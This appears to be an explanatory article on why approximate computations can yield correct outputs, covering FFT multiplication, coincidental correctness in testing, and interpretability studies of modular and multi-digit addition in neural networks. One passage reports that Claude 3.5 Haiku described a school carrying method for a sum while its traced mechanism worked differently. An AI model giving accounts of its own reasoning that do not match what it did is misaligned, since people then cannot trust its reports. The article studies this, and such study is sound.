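# Correct answers from approximate computations, and what tests of outputs miss

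## How a wrong calculation can give a right answer

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which its developers set by training it on examples. Such a network can give correct answers through a calculation that is only roughly correct, because its last step picks one option from a fixed list and discards everything else about the calculation. People mostly judge networks by their answers, but a network with a rough calculation can pass every test on familiar inputs and then fail on longer, rarer or deliberately chosen ones. Engineers met the same problem in numerical computing and software testing decades ago.

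A toy adding machine might work in decimals and round at the end. For 17 + 25, it computes 42.3 internally and prints 42. Rounding removes the error of 0.3, as it would any error below 0.5. Someone who sees only the printed sums cannot tell this machine from one that adds exactly.

Small internal errors can produce a wrong answer when a later step uses the internal values before the machine rounds them. Suppose each internal result is 0.1 too high and a bookkeeper adds up ten of them unrounded. The total is 1 too high, although each of the ten results would have rounded correctly. The errors add up because they all go in the same direction. If a coin toss decided whether each error went up or down, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would still round to the right number about 89 times in 100.

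### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a network that continues a text. It works on tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's lists by multiplying, adding and applying a simple nonlinear function. Much of this computation happens separately at each position in the text. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes attention weights, which sum to one, and mixes in information from other positions in those proportions. In an addition problem, attention brings together the digits of both numbers at the position where the model has to produce a digit of the answer.

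After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. In the simplest setting, it outputs the token with the highest logit. Many products instead draw a token at random, with higher-logit tokens more likely, but the simplest setting is the relevant one for a question with one right answer. Suppose that after "17 + 25 =" the logit of 42 is 9.1 and the next highest is 7.8, for 43. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival, here 1.3. An internal error that raises the logit of 43 by 1.2 relative to that of 42 doesn't affect the answer, but an error of 1.4 makes the margin negative and changes the answer to 43.

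Picking the highest logit thus serves the same purpose as rounding in the toy adder. A threshold is the value of an internal quantity at which the chosen output changes. The adder's thresholds around 42 are 41.5 and 42.5, so its internal value of 42.3 is only 0.2 away from giving a wrong answer, and a reader can't tell this from the printed 42.

Whether an error stays on the safe side of a threshold depends on the input. In-distribution inputs are like the ones in the training data, while out-of-distribution inputs differ from them systematically. For a network that learned addition from two-digit numbers, a new pair of two-digit numbers is in-distribution and a pair of twenty-digit numbers is not. Behavioural evaluation means judging a model only by its outputs on a set of test inputs, such as the 42. The mechanism is the computation inside the model that produces an output, and the 42.3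 is part of it.

### Exact, guaranteed and lucky calculations

Three different kinds of calculation can get a perfect score in a behavioural evaluation. An exact algorithm makes no internal error. A guaranteed approximation makes errors that stay within tolerance on every input it is meant for. A lucky approximation makes errors that stay within tolerance on the tested inputs but exceed it on others, so it is the only one of the three with a hidden flaw. Approximation is not a defect in itself. Engineers routinely get dependable results from floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle numbers with a fractional part, although it keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the rest away.

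Very large whole numbers can be multiplied exactly, or by an approximate method that still gives the exact product. Long multiplication is exact, but the work grows with the square of the number of digits. In 1970, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a much faster method. It treats the digits of each number as a list, rewrites both lists as combinations of waves (a Fourier transform), multiplies the transformed lists entry by entry, and transforms the result back. The waves involve irrational numbers, which a computer can store only approximately, so the entries of the final list contain small errors. Because the true entries are whole numbers, the program rounds each one to the nearest integer before carrying. If every error is below 0.5, the product is exact.

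The guarantee takes a theorem. Percival, in *Rounding Errors in Complex Floating-Point Multiplication*, gives one for lists x and y of length 2ⁿ. The rounded result is exact if

|x| · |y| · ((1 + ε)³ⁿ · (1 + εα)³ⁿ⁺¹ · (1 + β)³ⁿ − 1) < 1/2

Here |x| and |y| measure the size of the lists, ε bounds the relative error of one ordinary arithmetic operation, εα bounds that of one multiplication of complex numbers, and β bounds the error in the stored wave values. The bracket grows with n because a longer list needs more steps, and each step can add error. The 1/2 on the right is the rounding threshold, so anyone who first checks that the inequality holds is guaranteed an approximation that rounds to the right answer.

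Percival put the constant α at √5 in 2002, after comparing low-precision and high-precision results on several million random inputs. The accompanying proof was wrong, and nobody noticed for five years. But the value was correct, and Richard Brent, Percival and Paul Zimmermann later proved it.

Many programmers skip the inequality and tune the method by trial. *FFT is less precise than you think* (purplesyringa, 2023) describes how they cut the numbers into the largest chunks that seem to work, since larger chunks run faster, try some multiplications, and shrink the chunks if a product is wrong. purplesyringa ran a multiplication library built this way on random inputs for 20 hours, in eight parallel threads, and found no errors. An input designed to cause errors, a list of numbers that followed a rounded cosine curve, produced one in under five seconds.

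On random data the small errors point in unrelated directions, so after k steps their sum is typically near √k times a single error, but in the worst case they line up and the sum is k times a single error. The transform of the cosine list is concentrated in a couple of very large entries, and the errors in those entries dominate the result, with little to cancel them. Twenty hours of random testing had measured the typical error thoroughly but not the worst-case error. The program had seemed safe for numbers of a million digits, but accounting for the cosine input reduced the limit to about 600,000 digits.

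How much such a flaw matters depends on who chooses the inputs. Random numbers would probably never have exposed this one, so it does no harm to a user who multiplies only random numbers. But the post appeared on a site for programming contests, where participants try to break one another's programs and could choose inputs that trigger the flaw.

A program can also check its own answer. Sainudiin and Steinke (2013), in *A Rigorous Extension of the Schönhage-Strassen Integer Multiplication Algorithm*, report that a plain low-precision version usually but not always gave correct products for numbers of 120 digits (in base 256). They replace every internal number with an interval certain to contain the true value. If the final interval holds exactly one whole number, that number is the answer; if it holds several, the program reports an error. The arithmetic is still approximate, but the program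 never returns a wrong product. With ordinary double precision, this version could usually certify products of numbers up to 75,000 digits long. Their unoptimized version ran slower than the method without intervals.

### Coincidental correctness

Software testers call a right answer from a wrong calculation "coincidental correctness". Lee White, Edward Cohen and Steven Zeil treat it as an inherent limit of testing in a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983). In their version, an input takes the wrong path through a program and happens to produce the same output as it would on the right path. They assume a judge, called an oracle, who decides whether the output values are correct but not whether the program computed them correctly. Anyone who carries out a behavioural evaluation judges outputs in the same way.

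*Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs* (Morell and Hamlet, 1981) gives the example of a small program that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. If a is greater than b, it correctly returns a; otherwise it returns −a instead of b. With a = 1 and b = −1, it returns 1, which is correct. With a = −1 and b = 1, it also returns the correct answer, because −a happens to equal b. These two tests run every line and every path of the program, and both pass. But with a = 2 and b = 5, the program would return −2 instead of 5.

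Sometimes the choice of test guarantees that a fault stays hidden. In *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, Hierons describes a billing system that takes 20% off a customer's electricity charge once the customer has bought at least b units of water. To check where the discount begins, a tester tries a customer with exactly b units of water and no electricity. The electricity charge is zero with or without the discount, so the bill is correct wherever the programmer put the boundary, and the test cannot detect a misplacement of any size. Hierons defines coincidental correctness as producing the expected output for the wrong reason. In machine learning, the "Clever Hans" label, named after a horse that seemed to do sums, describes the same problem.

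Jeffrey Voas turned these observations into a general account of when a fault shows. Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, lists three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a program to fail. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, uses the names that stuck:

- Execution: the program reaches the faulty piece of code.
- Infection: the faulty code puts the program's internal data into an incorrect state.
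- Propagation: the incorrect state goes on to cause an incorrect output.

A fault can stay hidden if any one of these conditions fails. Almost any fault can go unnoticed in code that rarely runs. For a fault that runs without infecting, Voas imagines a line that should replace x by its remainder after division by 10,000,000, in a program where x is nearly always positive and below 100. Many other constants would give the same x for those values. For an infection that does not propagate, the example is a program that outputs x times y when y is almost always zero. When y is zero, the output is zero even if x is badly wrong.

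The toy adder meets the first two conditions but not the third. The faulty addition runs every time and produces an internal state of 42.3 instead of 42, but rounding stops the error from propagating. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly more complex example. A program should add 2 to its input but multiplies it by 3 instead, and a later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. For an input of 5, the internal value is 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes. For an input of 4, the internal value is 12 instead of 6, and the remainder is 0 instead of 2, so the test fails.

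In all these cases, the step that removes the error maps many possible inputs to few possible outputs. Rounding maps every value between 41.5 and 42.5 to a single integer. Choosing the highest logit is more drastic, since it reduces a score for every token in the vocabulary to the identity of one token. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller measure this reduction by the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs, and report that faults are more likely to survive testing where the ratio is high. They advise designers to make a module return as much of its internal state as is practical, contrary to the usual advice that modules should hide their workings.

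Testers can estimate where faults could go undetected without knowing whether any exist. To estimate propagation, the chance that a wrong value at some point in a program changes the output, a tool stops the program just after a chosen line, overwrites one variable with a random value, lets the program continue, and checks whether the output changes. If it changes in 3 runs out of 10, the estimate is 0.3. The tool doesn't need to know the correct output, because it compares the disturbed run with the undisturbed one. Researchers who study neural networks use much the same procedure, called an intervention, in which they change an internal value and watch the output. A low estimate means that a fault at that point could easily go undetected, and Voas points out in *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric* that the absence of failures is weaker evidence of correctness in a program where this can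 happen.

The parallel with neural networks is imperfect. "Incorrect internal state" has a clear meaning for a conventional program because the corrected program shows what the state should have been. A trained network has no corrected version to compare it with, so a researcher must work out what an internal value stands for before calling it wrong.

How often errors vanish in ordinary software depends heavily on where testers check for them. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) added checks by hand to 395 real defects in Java projects, so that each test run showed whether the defect had corrupted the program's state. For every test that failed, about 38 passed despite a corrupted state. Jahangirova and colleagues used 386 faults from the same benchmark and found practically no vanished errors when they tested single methods (the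 small units that make up a Java program). When they ran a whole program, a compiler with 132 known faults, the rate rose to 11.4%.

These figures are not directly comparable, since one study counted tests in existing suites and the other generated or gathered its own inputs. But both studies found that the errors disappear between the end of the faulty function and the final output. In a further experiment with two other programs, Abou Assi and colleagues found that every corrupted state they tracked survived to the end of the faulty function and vanished only afterwards. In their main collection, the runs that passed despite corruption also followed longer paths on average than the failing ones, with more branches, divisions and remainder operations. A behavioural evaluation of a language model likewise tests the whole program, with many layers between an early error and the output token.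 For whole programs, Jahangirova and colleagues recommend that testers check the intermediate steps too.

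## Small networks that add by angles

Small networks trained on modular addition are useful for checking the intermediate steps of a learned calculation, because researchers have worked out what many of the internal values stand for and can test every possible input. Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 7 is 4 because the count starts again after 12. In general, the inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by n. The network receives a and b and produces a logit for each of the n possible answers.

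### From numbers to angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on modular addition with n = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training pairs but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

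From the network's weights and internal values, Nanda and colleagues reconstructed a method that resembles moving the hand of a clock:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency f, the number a becomes the angle 2πfa/n, so adding 1 to a turns the hand by f/n of a full circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. It combines the two points into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using school identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Full turns drop out, as they do on a clock, so the network never has to subtract n.
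3. It compares the summed angle with the angle of each candidate answer k. The cosine of the difference is 1 if k is correct and smaller if k is wrong, unless the frequency shares a factor with n.

The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds up the results. If all frequencies count equally, the logit of answer k is

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n), summed over the frequencies f

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing them reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

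The real logits follow the formula only roughly. A version of the formula with a fitted weight for each frequency explained 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the fitted ones, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The loss is a penalty that shrinks as the network gives more probability to the right answer. So the part of the logits outside the formula was, on balance, a small error, and picking the highest logit removed it from the answer.

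### The margin on a 12-hour clock

Even without any such error, the formula can produce narrow wins. On a 12-hour clock with frequency 1 alone, the correct answer gets a logit of 1. The answers one hour to either side get cos 30° = 0.866, so the margin is 0.134. Frequency 5 alone gives the same margin, but there the closest rivals are five hours away, because five steps of 150° come to two full turns and 30°. Together, the two frequencies do much better:

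| Hours from the correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are now two hours from the correct one and have a logit of 1, so the margin is 1.0. The highest possible logit has doubled, but the margin is more than seven times as large. Each frequency gives a low score to the wrong answers that the other scores almost as high as the correct one.

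A larger n makes a single frequency much worse, because the angles crowd together. For n = 113 the margin is 1 − cos(360°/113), or about 0.0015, whichever frequency the network uses. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found would, with equal weights, give a margin of about 2.4, and the strongest rival would be 16 away from the correct answer. (The trained network weighted frequencies 42 and 52 roughly one and a half times as heavily as the other three.)

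### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, estimate how many frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin. They assume m frequencies, drawn at random and weighted equally, so that the correct answer has a logit of m. Their Theorem 4.7 gives a margin above δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

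m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here δ is the required margin as a share of the top logit. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 12.67/2.45, or about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough for a margin above 0.6. The number of frequencies required grows only logarithmically with n, reaching 13 at n = 1,000,000.

The probability of 0.9 is over the draw of frequencies, not over the inputs. The inputs appear in the formula for h(k) only through k − a − b, so every pair (a, b) has the same margin, and a given draw works either for all pairs or for none.

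The argument behind the theorem is that a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one only if its angle is close to a full turn at every frequency. Each added frequency makes this less likely. The proof takes some shortcuts, and McCracken and colleagues call the result a heuristic. The proof replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is never smaller and so overstates the margin. A later simplification overstates the chance of failure. With six frequencies, the estimate before that step is under 1%, while the theorem allows 10%. Trained networks also weight their frequencies unequally and do not pick them at random. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why a handful of frequencies is enough, not as a guarantee for any particular network. It does fit the experiments by McCracken and colleagues, who trained networks for n up to about 5,000 and found that the number of frequencies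 grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

They call the overall method an "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem". The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, suppose the answer leaves remainder 0 after division by 4 and remainder 1 after division by 3. Only 0, 4 and 8 meet the first condition, only 1, 4, 7 and 10 meet the second, and only 4 meets both. Mathematicians call each of the two lists a coset. A network can do the same with waves. A wave of frequency 3 gives its top score to exactly 0, 4 and 8, and a wave of frequency 4 gives its top score to exactly 1, 4, 7 and 10. Adding the two waves gives 4 a logit of 2 and no other number a logit above 1.

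This is exact only if the frequencies share suitable factors with n. When n is a prime such as 59, no frequency does, but the waves still produce rough lists. At frequency 15, a wave that peaks at 20 is nearly as high at 16 and 24, where it reaches 0.994. McCracken and colleagues call such a list an approximate coset. Several rough lists from different frequencies have only one strong candidate in common.

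McCracken and colleagues found mixed evidence that networks tend to learn exact lists. Networks trained with n = 66 favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. But across 100,000 training runs with n = 91 (7 × 13), networks used all frequencies about equally often. The second result led McCracken and colleagues to the approximate version.

### The Pizza variant

The method that Nanda and colleagues found has to multiply values derived from a by values derived from b, and attention can do this. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention weights so that the network could only add the two inputs before its next layer. With n = 59, such networks still learned the task. The researchers named the method these networks used Pizza and the earlier one Clock.

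A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction is half the summed angle, and all pairs with the same sum share that line. The network then uses absolute values, which ordinary network layers can compute easily, to get from the half-angle to the full sum. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are, and this distance carries over into the logit. With w = 2πf/n, the logit of answer k at one frequency is

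|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − k))

The second factor is the Clock logit, so the Pizza margin is the Clock margin times |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. On a 12-hour clock with frequency 1, the sum 3 + 3 has the full margin of 0.134, 1 + 5 has half of it, and 1 + 7 has none. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although they add up to 10 instead of 8.

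Adding frequency 5 helped the Clock a lot, but it does not help with 1 + 7, because opposite hours cancel at every odd frequency. They do not cancel at even frequencies, but those frequencies give the same score to any two answers six hours apart. With exactly these logits, 8 and 2 would tie as answers to 1 + 7. If n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For n = 59, the worst pairs at any one frequency have only 2.7% of the Clock's margin.

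Different pairs are nearly opposite at different frequencies, so one frequency can handle pairs that another handles poorly. Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing a trained Pizza network to a single circle. Its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network reduced to three circles still got every pair right.

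Even a network that uses every frequency keeps a trace of the problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed networks in which the extra factor appears squared. A trigonometric identity then splits the logit at each frequency into three waves:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − k)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − k)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − k)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − k))

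Each wave, summed over all frequencies, peaks at one answer. The tallest peak is at a + b, but false peaks half as high appear at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9 with n = 23, the network correctly scores 14 highest, followed by 10 and 18. He and colleagues prove that the correct peak is always the tallest and that larger weights widen its lead. The network therefore gives the right answer for every pair, using what they call a "flawed indicator function", a score that should be high for only one answer but is also raised for two wrong ones.

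### One algorithm or several

Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same algorithm, so an explanation of one network may not apply to the others. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) went furthest in seeking a shared explanation. It extended the method of Nanda and colleagues to group operations in general, which include modular addition and the combining of permutations. Zhong and colleagues then reported two algorithms for modular addition alone, sometimes both in one network. For permutations, Dashiell Stander and colleagues found networks that used cosets instead of the proposed general method.

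McCracken and colleagues think these accounts describe one algorithm at different levels of detail. Clock and Pizza networks can both narrow down the answer with approximate cosets, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. The accounts are compatible at that level, but a description coarse enough to cover both networks leaves out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which explains why some pairs have smaller margins than others.

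Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of network hardly differ inside. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs with n = 59, and also examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of Clock and Pizza. In a Clock, the first layer would already add the angles, so its values would lie on a circle. In both released networks, the values filled a disc, as the midpoints of a Pizza do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

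Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own statistics don't rule out a difference between the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues had proposed two measures to tell them apart. One compares how a logit responds to small changes in the representations of a and of b. The other, "distance irrelevance", is near 0 if the logit of the correct answer depends only on a − b, and near 1 if a − b makes no difference to it. The original Pizza network scored 0.17 and the original Clock network 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neither measure always identifies a network's design, but the two groups' averages on the first measure were still far apart.

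*Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network it checked, with n = 31. The logits of these networks therefore show almost no trace of the Pizza factor. High values alone don't show that a network is a Clock throughout, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found them in networks that receive a and b side by side, where the first layer forms the surface of a doughnut rather than a disc or a circle. The margin depends on how strongly the logits vary with a − b. This differs from network to network, and researchers can measure it without deciding what to call the algorithm.

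The choice of mathematical description can also hide a mechanism. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they too use only a few, which become visible when the numbers are written as powers of a single number and ordered by exponent. With n = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. For example, 3² gives 2, 3⁴ gives 4 and 3⁶ gives 1. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds the exponents 2 and 4 to get 3⁶, which gives 1. The networks do this addition with angles that correspond to the exponents.

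### What a complete test leaves open

With n = 113, a behavioural evaluation can cover all 12,769 input pairs and establish whether the network is correct, so nobody needs to understand the mechanism or prove anything from the weights. The random tests of the multiplication library could not establish correctness because they covered only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

But a perfect score on every pair does not show how much disturbance the answers tolerate. The formula for h(k) gets all 12,769 pairs right with a single frequency, and also with the five that Nanda and colleagues found. Rounding the logits to two decimal places breaks the single-frequency version, because the correct answer and both its neighbours then have a logit of 1.00. With five frequencies, the correct answer still leads by about 2.4 after rounding.

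In a more drastic test, He and colleagues took a trained network with n = 23 and replaced the nonlinear function in its middle layer with others not used in training. With x⁸, the network still answered every pair correctly, but its loss rose from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.051, about four million times as high, a change that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. With x³, accuracy fell to 3.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

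McCracken and colleagues tested random noise on groups of neurons (the individual units of a layer) that shared a frequency, multiplying every weight attached to them by a random factor. The loss stayed stable even when a typical factor changed a weight by about a quarter. They also deleted two groups of four neurons each, and accuracy barely changed. Like Voas's tool, which overwrote variables in a running program, these experiments measure tolerance by changing the inside of the system, and each covers only the kind of change the researchers chose.

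## Rules of thumb in language models' arithmetic

The small networks above learned only modular addition. A pretrained language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, and its mechanism is messier. When asked for only the answer to a short sum, many models give it as a single token, so the whole calculation has to happen in one pass through the layers. Researchers have examined the internals of several models on this task and found many heuristics, which are rules that help on some inputs but are not correct on all of them. The effects of these heuristics add up in the logits.

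### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They trained a more readable stand-in for part of the model, made of units called features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern. Then they worked out which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

Two main paths led to 95. In one, features for numbers of roughly the right size activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The size estimate was 3 too low, but in this simplified picture any estimate between 90 and 100 would have selected 95.

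The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because a neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't detect "adds up to 5" in one step. A neuron that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the second pair of problems contains the same four inputs as the first.

The stand-in only approximates the model, so the researchers checked the two paths by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the size path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit the account, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

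The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught at school. But when they traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same features as before. The model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and had separately developed its own way of calculating during training. Asking a model how it calculates therefore can't replace examining its mechanism.

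### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They first looked for the circuit, the parts of a network that account for one behaviour. They ran the model on a problem such as 226 − 68, then ran it again after replacing one component's activations (internal values) with those from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made 158 less probable or 38 more probable, the component mattered.

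In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, the separate units of attention, copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, and multiplication needed 20. Neurons in the second half of the model then produced the answer at that position. The researchers confirmed this with probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. The probes could read the answer reliably only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

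To test the circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with averages over many problems. They divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, then rescaled the result so that the intact model scored 1 and a model with every part averaged scored 0. The circuit's score, called faithfulness, averaged 0.96 across the four operations. A circuit gets the full score on a problem whenever the correct answer has the highest logit, however small its lead over the next token. An average below 1 means that on some problems another token had a higher logit than the correct answer.

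Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, and many of them directly raised the logits of answers that fitted the pattern. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the patterns into types:

- Range: one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
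- Remainder: one of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder after division by, say, 2 or 5.
- Digit pattern: a number has, for example, a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- Identical numbers: both numbers are the same, which in subtraction supports the answer 0.
- Several results: in division, the neuron supports a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

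One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of all answers in that range. On 226 − 68, it therefore supports 158 along with many wrong answers, and can single out 158 only in combination with other neurons. Suppose three neurons each add 1 to the logit of every answer that fits their pattern, and the patterns are "150 to 180", "ends in 8" and "leaves remainder 2 after division by 3". Then 158 gets 3, and the next-highest answers get 2.

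An automated procedure assigned 91% of the selected neurons to at least one type. The labels are loose, because the procedure required only about a 60% overlap between the problems a neuron responded to most and the problems that fitted the pattern. So a neuron labelled "150 to 180" may miss many of the results in that range.

The researchers then switched off all neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the heuristic applied, and generally by less on other problems. The drop was limited because other heuristics still supported the right answer and because some neurons had not responded to all the problems they should have. In a second test, the researchers switched off neurons for each problem from several heuristics that applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons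 from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer from applicable heuristics brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

### Why the mixture fails

Llama3-8B correctly answered 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the errors occurred because too few heuristics applied to the difficult problems or because the heuristics that applied gave too little support to the correct answer.

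The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly surprisingly, more heuristic neurons applied, on average, to the problems it got wrong, so the errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. But the neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was a little lower on those problems.

This can happen with the three imaginary neurons if the one for remainders adds only 0.2 instead of 1. The correct answer, 158, then gets 2.2, while 168 and 178 get 2 each. If any other part of the model favours 168 over 158 by 0.3, the answer now changes to 168. All three heuristics apply and are true of the correct answer, but their combined support for it is too weak.

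The evidence for this explanation is weak because the sample and the difference were both small. The researchers also measured only the support for the correct answer, but the margin depends equally on the support for the strongest wrong answer.

A model that uses a mixture of heuristics can be good or bad at arithmetic, so knowing that it uses them doesn't tell a tester how often it will be right. Nikankin and colleagues found the same general mechanism in all four models, but Pythia-6.9B answered only 30% of the additions correctly and GPT-J only 23%.

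### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. In all three, they could approximate the internal representation of a number a with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the number a on a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle that repeats every T steps, so its position on the circle with T = 10 gives the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a corkscrew, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix.

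To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a different sum and replaced the internal values for the first number with values calculated from the helix for a. This raised the logit of the answer a + b by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the real internal values for a. Values calculated from a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.1. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices of both numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 form the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock method, which is known from small networks that add by angles. They could not isolate the step that combines the two sets of angles.

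The line alone would be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers below 100, and it explained 99.7% of the variance in the values they fitted. Yet adding positions along this line gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of the sums with results below 100, while GPT-J got over 80% right. A small error in position can turn 95 into 94. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles provide redundancy against such errors, since 94 and 95 are at opposite points on the circle with T = 2.

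In both the helix and the bag-of-heuristics accounts, the model gets partial information about the answer's size and remainders, and it produces the correct answer because that answer best fits most of this information. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already reported that some parts of a model mainly approximate the answer's size, while others mainly determine properties such as whether it is odd or even.

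Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single algorithm with stages. Some of the rules, such as the one for identical numbers, don't obviously fit the helix account. The helix also explains multiplication and integer division less well than addition, and the evidence that the model forms a helix for the sum is weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the two older models.

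Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the two accounts in Llama-3.1-8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, as a heuristic neuron does, and the neurons in each group together produce the angle of the sum on one circle. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. At least in this layer, a heuristic neuron can also be part of an angle-based algorithm.

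The model also uses these neurons for questions about months. For "six months after August" it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues took some questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (10 + 20 = 30), and copied the internal result into an ordinary addition problem. The model output the correct sum in 63% of these trials. In those trials the addition was right and a later step went wrong, which is the reverse of coincidental correctness.

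### Near misses

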